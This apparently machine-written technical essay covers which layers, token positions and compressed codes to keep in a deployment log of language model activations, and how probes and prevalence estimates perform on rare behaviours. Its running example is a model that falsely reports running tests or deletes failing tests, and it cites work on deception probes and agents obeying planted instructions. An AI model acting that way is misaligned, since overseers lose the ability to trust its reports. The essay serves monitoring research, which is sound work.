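# What to Keep in a Deployment-Scale Log of Language Model Activations: Layers, Token Positions and Compressed Codes

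## Activations, and why a deployed model's cannot all be kept

A large language model is a program that predicts text one fragment at a time. For each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of many processing stages. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these models, read activations to detect things the text may not show. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announces a set of interpretability tools intended partly for studying gaps between the reasoning a model writes out and its internal state. An activation log is a record of activations from real use, full or compressed, that a company keeps to query later.

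The main reason to keep such a log is that people often learn too late what to look for. Suppose a company discovers in June that its model sometimes tells users it has run tests that it never ran. The company will want to know whether this also happened in March, how often, and in what sort of conversation. A retrospective query searches old logs for a behaviour that nobody had named when the logs were recorded. It can use only what the log contains, and a complete log is enormous. The company therefore has to decide in advance which part to keep, and any choice will make some recurring behaviours impossible to find later.

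### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The fragments of text, called tokens, are words or pieces of words, each with an identifying number in a fixed vocabulary. A model turns each token into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately.

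Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes a change and adds it on, so that the vector at a token position is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Write $x_{\ell,t}$ for the vector at token position $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ for everything that the layer computes. Then

$$x_{\ell,t} = x_{\ell-1,t} + F_\ell(x_{\ell-1,1}, \dots, x_{\ell-1,t}).$$

The total starts from a vector for the token itself, $x_{0,t}$, and after the last layer the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token. "Activation" on its own means this residual-stream vector after a given layer. Because $F_\ell$ takes in the vectors at all positions up to $t$, the activation at one token can carry information about the whole conversation so far, but not about later tokens.

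Layers contribute different things. *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind's announcement of an earlier set of tools, roughly describes early layers as recalling facts, such as that Michael Jordan plays basketball, and later layers as recognising more complex concepts, such as whether a text is factual. But because each layer only adds to the total, neighbouring layers also have much in common.

### Two instruments for reading an activation

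Nobody can read a vector of several thousand numbers by eye. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property, using examples in which they already know whether the property is present. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the coordinates:

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b.$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each coordinate of the activation $x$, and $b$ is a constant. The probe score is $s$, and a threshold turns it into a yes or a no. Other probes are small neural networks. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reviews cases including the shallow networks that Azaria and Mitchell trained in 2023 to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Every probe needs somebody to name the property and collect examples of it first, which is a problem if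 the log is meant to find behaviours that nobody has named yet.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no such list. It is a network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and it learns the dictionary from the activations themselves. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the technical paper behind the 2024 announcement, define it by an encoder and a decoder:

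$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns the activation into a much longer list of strengths $f(x)$, one for each dictionary entry, and the function $\sigma$ sets nearly all of them to zero. In Lieberum and colleagues' version, an entry keeps its strength only if it exceeds a threshold that the network learns for that entry. The decoder multiplies each remaining strength by its entry's direction and adds up the results to give $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the original activation. Training penalises both the approximation error and the number of non-zero strengths. An SAE latent is a dictionary entry together with its strength on a given token.

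The dictionaries in *Gemma Scope* range from about 16,000 latents to about a million. Researchers work out afterwards what a latent stands for by reading the passages in which it is active. One of Google DeepMind's examples responds to idioms. An SAE's approximation of the activations is never perfect. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper on the newer tools, lists measuring how much SAEs miss as an open problem, since a smaller dictionary leaves out entirely some features that a larger one captures.

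### The size of the full record

The estimates below assume a model with 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers. It serves one billion tokens a day, in one million conversations of 1,000 tokens each, counting both user and model text. These figures are chosen for easy arithmetic, and every daily total below grows in proportion to the traffic.

If each number takes 2 bytes, as in bf16, a common 16-bit format, one activation takes 8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes. That is twice the 8 KiB (8,192 bytes) that *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) gives for Llama-3.1 8B, a much smaller open model from Meta. Eighty layers take 1,310,720 bytes per token, or about 1.31 MB. A billion tokens a day therefore take about 1.31 petabytes (PB) a day. A petabyte is a million gigabytes.

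| What the log keeps | Per token | Per conversation | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at all 80 layers | 1.31 MB | 1.31 GB | 1.31 PB | 478 PB |
| Activations at one layer | 16,384 bytes | 16.4 MB | 16.4 TB | 5.98 PB |
| Token identifiers only | 4 bytes | 4 KB | 4 GB | 1.46 TB |

The bottom row is the text itself, and activations are hard to keep because they take so much more space. A single layer takes 4,096 times as much as the text, and all 80 layers take about 328,000 times as much. *Llama Scope* (2024), a project that trained SAEs on Llama-3.1 8B, gives the same factor of 4,096 for one layer, based on 8K bytes of activations and 2 bytes of text. The example in the table allows four bytes of text per token because two bytes can distinguish only 65,536 tokens. A company can keep transcripts for years at little cost, and could in principle run the model on them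 again to regenerate activations.

Searching the log would also be slow or expensive. Lieberum and colleagues needed a disk read speed of more than 1 GiB per second to train a single SAE on a 9-billion-parameter model without waiting for data. At 1 GiB per second, reading one day of the example's full log would take two weeks, and reading one day of a single layer would take a little over four hours. Reading from many disks in parallel would be faster, but the company would pay for this again with every query that scans the whole log.

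### What research projects have stored

Keeping petabytes of activations is still physically possible. For the first Gemma Scope, in 2024, Google DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 PB) of activations to disk. The models were small, mostly the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and the text resembled their training data and did not come from users. Lieberum and colleagues collected activations at three sites in each layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Eight billion tokens at one site in one layer of the 9B model took about 100 TiB. They stored each number in 32 bits, twice as many as in the example, and still judged that storing the activations cost less than regenerating them for each SAE they trained.

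The running example would produce 20 PiB in about 17 days at 16 bits, or in under nine days at 32 bits. A research project can stop collecting when it has enough data and delete the data when training ends, but a deployed service produces another 20 PiB every two or three weeks for as long as it runs.

Gemma Scope 2 covered the Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues largely kept the training method of the first release, including the three sites per layer and the way of shuffling the data. They added models that span several layers at once, whose input batches grow with the number of layers. Google DeepMind says the project stored approximately 110 petabytes "of data". That would equal 84 days of the example's full log, but the figure may include more than activations, so the 20 PiB figure from 2024 is a better comparison.

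The company Goodfire has worked at a scale closer to that of a present-day service. Its undated post *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes capturing activations at one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. The activations for three billion tokens took up about 33 TB after compression, or 11,000 bytes per token, the same order of magnitude as the example's 16,384. An eight-GPU machine handled 14,000 tokens per second while capturing activations, slightly more than the example's average of 11,600.

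That speed makes the task look somewhat easier than it is, because Goodfire ran the model only over existing texts, where it can process many tokens at once, and skipped the slower work of generating replies token by token. A log written live would have to cover both. Goodfire also had to track where each vector came from, because a fast server mixes tokens from unrelated requests into one batch and splits long prompts into pieces. Its software sorted the vectors back into sequences and labelled each vector with its source text and position. A deployment log needs the same labels to show whether two similar activations came from the same conversation.

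The methods that SAE training projects use to limit storage do not work for a log. *Llama Scope* generated activations as training used them and never saved the full set. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* reports that training can reuse a smaller store of activations many times, with a saving of at least eightfold in every configuration tested and 64-fold in some. Reuse works because an SAE needs enough variety in its training data, and one ordinary passage can replace another, but a log used to search for a rare behaviour must include the specific conversations where it occurs.

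### Whether developers archive activations from deployment

Developers use activations in live services. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes classifiers that monitor the activations of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, during generation. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the stream of text to the user while a separate check examines the content, and it blocks the answer if the check confirms the harm. Google has also added probes to its production Gemini deployments, according to the acknowledgements in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). But these classifiers need an activation only until they have computed a score. The server can then discard the vector, so live scoring does not imply that anyone stores activations.

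Most of what companies publish about retention concerns text. On its consumer plans, Anthropic keeps the inputs and outputs of flagged conversations for up to two years and the "trust and safety classification scores" for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. The policy does not mention activations, so it is unclear whether any of the scores come from them. OpenAI promises eligible business customers that it will not retain their prompts or responses, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It is testing a system that looks for misuse across related interactions and returns only a limited signal to the company. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) also focuses on customers' content when it contrasts the two companies. None of these documents settles whether an activation computed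 from a customer's prompt would count as customer content.

As of October 2026, no developer appears to have said publicly that it archives activations from deployment. This is only weak evidence that none does, since companies have little reason to publicize their internal logs and a passing mention in a long technical document is easy to miss. Without public accounts of such archives, evidence on what can be recovered from an activation log has to come from research models and from probes that run live.

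### Three ways to shrink the same array

The full record is an array with three sides: layers, token positions, and the numbers in each vector. If a log keeps $L$ layers and $P$ token positions a day, and spends $B$ bytes on each vector, its daily size is

$$\text{bytes per day} = L \times P \times B.$$

The full record takes 80 layers × 1,000,000,000 token positions × 16,384 bytes per vector, which is the 1.31 PB from before. A company can reduce each of these three factors independently. It can keep only some layers. It can keep only some positions, such as the last token of each reply, or pool many positions into a single vector, for example by averaging them. It can also replace each vector with a code, meaning any compressed record that stands in for the original: the same numbers in fewer bits (quantisation), a short list of SAE latents, or a probe score.

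Keeping 4 of the 80 layers shrinks the log by a factor of 20, keeping one token in ten by a factor of 10, and storing each number in 1 byte instead of 2 by a factor of 2. These factors multiply, so together they shrink the log 400-fold, to 3.3 TB a day. A harsher scheme keeps one layer and one average vector for each conversation, still at 2 bytes per number, and produces 16.4 GB a day, only about four times the size of the text.

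The choices affect the log's size independently, but a behaviour can be found later only if its trace survives all of them. If its only trace is at one token in one layer, a log that drops either the token or the layer loses it. Some codes also combine two of these choices. McDougall and colleagues trained crosscoders, variants of the SAE that describe four layers with a single set of latents, so logging those latents would settle both which layers to cover and which code to use.

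## What it means for a log to preserve evidence of recurrence

The recurrence signal is the information that shows that a behaviour occurs in more than one conversation or repeatedly within one. Whether a log preserves this signal depends on what someone later queries it for. For example, a daily total of flagged conversations might show that invented test results became more common in April, but nobody could use it to find the conversations.

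### Four queries

The company whose model claimed to have run tests that it never ran might put four kinds of query to its log:

- Counting a known behaviour over time. The staff have a definition and a trained probe, and they want the prevalence of invented test results, meaning the share of conversations that contain one, for each month since March.
- Searching for more cases of an example found later. In June a user forwards a conversation in which the model invented a result, and the staff want to read the others like it.
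- Discovering a recurring behaviour that nobody has named. In several hundred conversations the model deleted a failing test instead of repairing the code. Nobody has complained, and the staff have no example to start from.
- Ordering, meaning repetition or sequence within a conversation. Did the model announce success before the test tool returned an error, or after it? The first could be a hasty guess, while the second is a false report.

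Counting how often a behaviour recurs requires only totals, provided that the detector's errors are well understood. Finding specific instances requires records that can be traced to individual conversations, and working out the order of events requires records from more than one point in each conversation. Of these tasks, discovering new behaviours depends most on how detailed the log is, because nobody can tune a detector for a behaviour they have not thought of.

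### The limit on every code

Let $Y$ record whether the behaviour occurred in a conversation, let $X$ be the full activations, and let $Z$ be a code computed from $X$ alone. The code can then reflect the behaviour only through the activations, which statisticians write as a chain, $Y \to X \to Z$. For any such chain the data-processing inequality holds:

$$I(Y;X) \ge I(Y;Z).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality means that processing the activations cannot add information about the behaviour. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) proves that, with two classes, the best possible classifier on $Z$ makes at least as many errors as the best possible classifier on $X$. This holds because anyone with the full log of activations can compute the code from it and then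 run the code's best detector.

The two sides are equal when the code keeps everything that the activations reveal about $Y$. This has to hold separately for each behaviour. A code that records only the language of each conversation loses little of the evidence needed to count replies in French, but nearly all of the evidence needed to count invented test results.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a fixed model's activations are a function of what the model has read. If $O$ is that complete input and $A$ the activations, then $I(Y;A \mid O) = 0$, so the activations add no information about $Y$ for an ideal detector that already has the input. A complete transcript and the model's weights therefore contain all the information in an activation log. The log's advantage is practical, because a simple detector may find in the activations what it could not extract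 from the text.

### Why a smaller code can still win

The inequality compares ideal detectors, and real ones have limited computing power and few labelled examples. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace mutual information with a quantity that depends on who is looking. They fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the observer can actually use, and write $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ for the lowest average prediction loss that any member of the family achieves when it sees $X$. Usable information is the improvement over seeing nothing:

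$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

An encrypted message in principle carries as much information as the plain text, but a reader who can't decrypt it can use almost none of that information. Processing the message by decrypting it creates usable information. A code can do the same for a linear probe if it brings out a property that the probe could not otherwise detect.

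Scarce labels give compact codes another advantage. Turgeman and Tirer study two classes of points in $d$ dimensions, with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same random spread $\sigma$ in every direction. Their classifier averages $N$ labelled examples of each class to estimate the centres, then assigns each new point to the nearer one. With $S = \lVert\mu\rVert^2/\sigma^2$ measuring how far apart the classes are, its error rate is approximately

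$$Q\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\sqrt{\left(\frac{d}{2S}+1\right)\frac{1}{N}+\frac{d}{4S}\cdot\frac{1}{N^2}+1}}\right),$$

where $Q(a)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $a$. Every dimension adds some noise to the estimated centres, but only the direction of $\mu$ helps to separate the classes. A code that projects the points onto $k$ dimensions and keeps the whole of $\mu$ replaces $d$ with $k$ in the formula. Turgeman and Tirer prove that this lowers the approximate error for every finite $N$.

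For $S = 4$, the formula gives these error rates for a full 8,192-dimensional activation and for a 64-dimensional code:

| Labelled examples per class | Full activation | 64-dimensional code |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 2.3% |
| 100,000 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

With ten examples of each class, a classifier trained on the full vector does little better than chance. With 100,000, the code's advantage over the full vector has almost disappeared, as the data-processing inequality requires.

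The projection must keep $\mu$. Turgeman and Tirer show how to learn a suitable projection from unlabelled data, but in their model the two classes are equally common, so the difference between them stands out. In the table's example, that difference adds $4\sigma^2$ to the variance along its direction, four times the background variance. If one conversation in 100,000 showed the behaviour, the difference would add only $0.00016\sigma^2$, and an unlabelled log would give little reason to keep that direction. The result explains why compression can help with a behaviour that a code happens to retain, but it doesn't show that a code chosen in advance will retain a rare one.

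Experiments on language models also give mixed results. Several compress activations to their leading principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), keeping 64 components changed a probe's ranking score by less than one percentage point. But *H-Probes* (2026) reports that probes for hierarchical structure improved substantially between 10 and 50 components, so compression that barely affects the detection of one property can weaken the detection of another. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) found that a tuned number of components matched or beat the full vector on Pythia, a family of small open models, and that noisier labels favoured stronger compression. With only about 100 training samples, however, the best number of dimensions was high again, which the paper links to a weak match between the task and the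 leading components. Having few labels therefore does not always favour a smaller code, and tuning the code's size also requires labels.

The evidence on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is similarly mixed. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* reports that probes on SAE latents outperformed probes on raw activations for harassment, violence and hallucinations, but did worse at classifying the sentiment of film reviews when there were few labels. The SAE probes also generalised worse in two of four tests on a different kind of text. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found no average gain from adding SAE probes to a set of other methods when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were noisy.

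These experiments all test for a property named in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this explains many of the disappointing results for SAEs, since an SAE's reconstruction holds less information than the activation and a direct probe is hard to beat on a known concept. They expect SAEs to do better at listing concepts that nobody had specified. If they are right, a code that is worse for counting a known property could still be better for discovering new ones.

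### Measuring what a code loses

To measure the loss, a company can keep both the full activations and the code for a sample of conversations, and run the same query on both. The difference in results is the loss for that query. It can be negative, because a real detector, unlike an ideal one, can do better on the code than on the full activations.

| Query | Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
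| Counting | Recall at a fixed false-positive rate; error of the prevalence estimate | Set the threshold so that, say, 0.1% of harmless conversations trigger it, and find the share of true cases flagged; then compare the estimated prevalence with the true one |
| Searching | Recall of retrieved neighbours | Take the 100 conversations nearest to an example in the full log, and find how many are also among the nearest 100 in the code |
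| Discovering | Agreement of clusters | Group the conversations once by activations and once by code, and find how often the two groupings agree on whether a pair belongs together |
| Ordering | Order recovered | Find the share of event pairs that the code places in the right sequence, and the share of repetitions it reveals |

Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of true cases that a detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, and specificity is one minus that rate.

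Two of these measures can mislead. Agreement with the full log's neighbours is useful only if those neighbours are the right ones, so where staff have confirmed some cases by reading them, counting how many of those cases appear in each list is a better test. Cluster agreement depends mostly on common topics. Ten conversations with a rare behaviour form 45 pairs, while a day's million conversations form about 500 billion. A code could scatter all ten and still show near-perfect agreement. To detect this, the company would have to plant a known rare behaviour in the sample and check whether its 45 pairs stay together.

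On the ordering test, a code that gives both sequences the same record scores 50%, no better than guessing. A single average vector per conversation scores close to that because averaging discards token positions.

### Ten cases in a million

Suppose ten of the example's one million daily conversations contain an invented test result. A detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate flags nine of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the other 999,990 conversations, so fewer than 1% of its flags are true cases.

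This may be acceptable for a search, since the staff could read 1,009 conversations to find nine, or have another model read them first. It is a bigger problem for counting. If the number of true cases doubled to 20, the expected number of flags would rise only from 1,009 to 1,018. That increase would not be visible on a daily chart, because chance alone typically moves the number of false alarms by about 32 from one day to the next.

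A search from a few examples usually has to rely on a weaker detector. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for spam and dishonesty on one to ten positive examples. They compared using equally few negatives with using many more (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). For the five best probes, the extra negatives raised recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 9.3 percentage points on spam and 3.4 points on dishonesty. A deployment log can supply these negatives because it holds many ordinary conversations. But a 1% false-positive rate means 10,000 false alarms a day in the example, and Tyagi and Heimersheim warn that spam is a simple concept for a modern model.

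### Correcting the count

If a detector's error rates are known, the company can estimate prevalence without reading every flagged conversation. Let $\pi$ be the true prevalence, $p$ the share of conversations flagged, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity. Flags come from true cases that the detector catches and from harmless conversations that it flags by mistake:

$$p = s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi) = (s+c-1)\pi + (1-c).$$

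Solving for $\pi$ gives an estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in the same way:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

The correction works well for common behaviours. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applied it to a classifier that looks for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents and has a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%. The classifier flagged 26.1% of the add-ons, and the corrected figure was 26.5%. But in the running example, a classifier with the same error rates would flag about 58,000 harmless conversations a day to find eight of the ten true cases.

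With the example's figures, $p = 0.00100899$, $s = 0.9$ and $c = 0.999$, the formula returns exactly ten cases in a million, but only because the false-positive rate is known exactly. If the true rate were 0.11% and the company still believed it was 0.10%, the estimate would be 121 cases in a million. If the true rate were 0.09%, the estimate would be minus 101. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero and treats the correction as valid only when the flag rate is at least $1-c$.

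More checking reduces this error only slowly. The staff would have to check about 49 million harmless conversations by hand to bring the standard error from this source down to five cases in a million, which is still half the true number. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) likewise finds that uncertainty in the false-positive rate dominates when violations are rare, so most of the checking has to go to negatives. Logging more traffic would reduce the day-to-day noise but not this error.

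The correction also fails when its denominator is small. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies the denominator as Youden's J, a standard summary of a test's quality, and warns that the estimate becomes unstable as J approaches zero. With 5% recall and a 4% false-positive rate, J is 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in the flag rate becomes an error of 10 points in the prevalence. The correction also can't help when a detector flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that an AI judge monitoring transaction agents in production flagged none of the conversations in one set, so its results gave no information about the true defect rate in that set.

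One option is to count within a smaller group where the behaviour is common. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports that mention pregnancy, dealt with a prevalence near one in a thousand by applying the correction only to a preselected group of reports with an apparent prevalence about a thousand times higher. A company could filter its log in the same way, but it would then need a separate estimate of the cases the filter misses.

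Measuring a trend requires less accuracy from a detector than measuring an absolute rate, provided that false alarms are negligible. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) shows that if a judge misses a constant share of rare cases and raises almost no false alarms, the misses lower every measured rate but cancel out when the rates are compared. A detector that always catches half the cases can still show that a behaviour has doubled. In the ten-in-a-million example, false alarms are far from negligible, so a doubling of true cases raises the number of flags by less than 1%.

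### From probe scores to usable alarms

Researchers often summarise a probe by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC averages over every threshold, while a search for rare behaviour uses only thresholds that keep false alarms low.

Gao's paper measures the gap between the two. It fixed thresholds on separate calibration data, aiming for false-alarm rates of at most 5% or 10%, and then applied them to test data. The first two rows below are for monitors that combined activations with text, and the others are for monitors that used activations alone.

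| What the monitor had to detect | AUROC | Caught at the 5% setting | Caught at the 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes user inputs | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Coming refusals | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| An agent about to obey planted instructions | 0.922 | 0 of 38 | 4 of 38 |
| A web agent about to fail its task | 0.874 | no usable threshold | no usable threshold |

In the third row, the AUROC is for single attempts, while the detection figures are for cases of ten attempts. A false alarm on any safe attempt counted as an error for the whole case. If a probe raises a false alarm on 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it raises at least one in 40% of ten-attempt cases. If the attempts are not independent, the rate for a case can be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

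The running example has the same problem on a larger scale. A probe that scores 1,000 tokens per conversation, with a false-positive rate of 0.1% per token, would flag at least one token in 63% of harmless conversations if the errors were independent. Errors on neighbouring tokens are probably correlated, which would lower the figure, but the company cannot work out by how much from the per-token rate, so it has to measure false alarms per conversation.

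*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports a tradeoff between missed leaks and false alarms in a probe designed to detect when an AI agent leaks information. With a threshold set on individual calls, the probe detected 31 of 38 leaking calls but raised false alarms in 30 of 51 episodes in which the agent had refused. Setting the threshold on whole episodes reduced false alarms to 2 of 51, but the probe then detected only 8 of the 38 leaks.

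The web-agent row is empty because Gao had only 23 independent harmless units for calibration. To be 95% confident that a threshold keeps the false-alarm rate below $\alpha$, one needs at least $\log 0.05 / \log(1-\alpha)$ such units, which is 59 for a rate of 5% and 2,995 for the 0.1% in the running example. Even a certified threshold can fail on new data. In the planted-instructions test, the main activation monitor's 10% threshold gave false alarms in 14 of 75 harmless cases, or 18.7%. Gao calculates that a result that high would have about a 0.2% chance of occurring if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution.

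These results are good reason to distrust a high AUROC as evidence that a log will support a search for rare behaviour. They do not show that activation monitors fail in general, since adding activations to the text-based monitor raised detection at the 5% setting by 26 percentage points for high-stakes inputs and by 11 points for refusals. The planted-instructions test used one 7-billion-parameter model and had 38 positive cases, two fewer than Gao had required in advance.

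### Recurring false alarms and shared codes

Suppose that 500 users of a coding assistant paste in the same template, which includes the line "confirm that all tests pass". A probe for invented test results responds to that wording and flags all 500 conversations, although the model behaved properly in each. The flags recur only because the template does, yet in a cluster analysis these near-identical conversations would stand out far more than the ten scattered conversations in which the model did invent results.

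Shared templates also make daily counts of false alarms less predictable. If false alarms are independent, a daily count of 1,000 typically varies by about 32 by chance. But if two popular templates each produce half of them, the count drops by 500 when one template goes out of use. Gao's tests show such clustering on a small scale. At the 5% setting, a text-based monitor raised only two false alarms, both on tasks in the workplace chat program Slack, so its false-alarm rate was 14% on those tasks and 2.7% overall.

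A log can deal with this if each record links to its transcript and account, so that staff can group conversations by template. But they should not discard the duplicates. If the template does cause the model to invent results, there are 500 real cases to count, even though they reveal only one new problem.

Evidence of recurrence is harder to recover when two different behaviours receive the same code. Suppose a code records only that the model reported passing tests. Ten conversations in which the model invented the result then look identical to 990 in which it ran the tests. A detector that reads only the code cannot flag the ten without also flagging the 990. If the next day brings 100 invented results and 900 real ones, the count for that code is still 1,000. More labels and a better classifier would not help, because the code does not record the difference. Staff would have to look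 elsewhere, for instance by checking the transcripts to see whether the test tool ran.

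## Which layers to keep

Dropping layers is the simplest way to shrink an activation log, because the remaining activations are unchanged and any later probe can use them. In the running example, one layer takes 16.4 TB a day and all 80 take 1.31 PB. Live monitors vary in how many layers they use. Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash use one fixed layer from the middle of the model (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 at once. Either choice is practical for a live monitor because the server has already computed the vectors, but a log has to store each one.

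The case for keeping a single middle layer rests on three claims:

- Information about behaviour peaks at middle depth. Early layers mostly describe the words, and the last few mostly prepare the next token.
- Neighbouring layers largely repeat one another, so a second layer adds little.
- The same depth serves most behaviours.

If all three were true, a company could drop 79 of its 80 layers at little cost.

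### Where the signal is strongest

If "information" means mutual information, it cannot peak in the middle. The model computes each layer's activations from those of the layer before. Let $X_\ell$ stand for the activations at layer $\ell$ for every token of a conversation. For any later layer $m$, the chain is $Y \to X_\ell \to X_m$, and the data-processing inequality gives

$$I(Y;X_\ell) \ge I(Y;X_m).$$

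An early layer, kept for every token, contains all the information in the later layers, because anyone with the model's weights can recompute them from it. But usable information, meaning how much a simple probe can extract, can peak at a later layer. By the middle of the model, earlier layers may have combined several words into a representation of something like "the tool never ran". A linear probe on layer 2 can't combine the words itself.

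For the inequality to hold, the log must also keep every token position. If the log keeps only the last token's activations, a later layer can contain more information than an early one, because attention has had more layers in which to bring in information from earlier tokens. A company that keeps few positions therefore has more reason to choose a late layer.

Layer sweeps often find no clear peak. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) trained a linear probe for deception at every layer of four sizes of Gemma 3. Every layer past 30% of the model's depth, including the last, gave an AUROC above 0.996. The best was layer 8 of 26 in the smallest model, then 33 of 34, 23 of 48 and 27 of 62 as model size increased, but these positions mean almost nothing because the layers differed so little.

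The probes also did suspiciously well near the start, with AUROCs above 0.98 within the first 15–20% of layers. The paper warns that they may be detecting the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) rather than the deception, so it excludes the first 30% of layers when picking the best one. Later layers can also carry traces of the system prompt, so the plateau may partly reflect an easy test.

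*Refit the Probe* (2026) found that the top-scoring layer can also change between fine-tuning runs with different random seeds. It therefore picks the shallowest layer whose probe accuracy is within 0.5 percentage points of the maximum. This rule suits a log because staff can recompute more of the other layers from a shallower one.

In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) studied whether activations reveal that an AI agent is about to obey instructions planted in the material it reads. A side experiment on synthetic cases compared layers 6, 13, 20 and 27 of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B. Monitors ranked the cases well at all four layers, but thresholds calibrated in one domain became miscalibrated in another, even where the ranking was perfect.

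For a log, this drift matters more for counting than for searching. Staff can search without a threshold by reading the 1,000 highest-scoring conversations, but they need an accurate false-positive rate to estimate how common a rare behaviour is. Sinha reports the drift for the ablation as a whole, so there is no sign that a different layer would have prevented it.

These sweeps suggest that almost any layer after the first third, including a middle layer, is a safe choice for behaviours this easy to detect.

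### What a second layer adds

Neighbouring layers have similar activations because each layer only adds to the residual stream. But a behaviour could show up in what one layer adds, so similar activations do not guarantee that probes on them will detect it equally well. It is better to test whether a probe catches more cases when given more layers.

The results of that test conflict. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trained lie probes with different levels of access to a model's layers. On Llama and Qwen models, nearly all the gain from access came with the first hidden layer the auditor could see. On Mistral, deeper layers also helped.

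Cunningham and colleagues found a clearer benefit from using every layer. They joined the activations of all layers into one long vector per token and trained a linear probe on it to detect harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain such content. They set each probe's threshold so that it refused only 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. The all-layer probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, and they report that probes on fewer layers consistently missed more. The test covers one model and one family of harms, and the testers could not adapt their attacks to the probe. A probe on more layers also has more weights to fit, which may account for part of the gain.

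A flat AUROC and a real gain from extra layers are compatible, because AUROC barely registers differences at a strict threshold. Suppose that each layer yields a score with normally distributed noise, that true cases score five standard deviations higher than harmless ones on average, and that the noise at any two layers has a correlation of $\rho$. Averaging the scores of $L$ layers multiplies the separation by

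$$\sqrt{\frac{L}{1+(L-1)\rho}}.$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, the results are:

| Layers averaged | Separation | AUROC | True cases missed at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 0.9998 | 2.81% |
| 6 | 5.22 | 0.9999 | 1.65% |
| 80 | 5.27 | 0.9999 | 1.48% |

The extra layers cut missed cases almost by half but raise AUROC by only 0.0001. Six layers give most of that reduction, and in the running example they take up 98.3 TB a day, less than a tenth of the full log. The benefit depends heavily on how correlated the layers are. At $\rho = 0.99$, averaging all 80 layers would reduce the misses only to 2.65%. Layers that are far apart are probably less correlated than neighbours, so a company that keeps several would probably benefit more from spreading them out.

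### Six layers in the FIBS study

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) took activations from six spaced layers, at 30%, 42%, 55%, 67%, 80% and 90% of a model's depth. In an 80-layer model, these would be layers 24, 34, 44, 54, 64 and 72. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model makes a statement that it believes to be false. They trained four kinds of probe on each of nine models.

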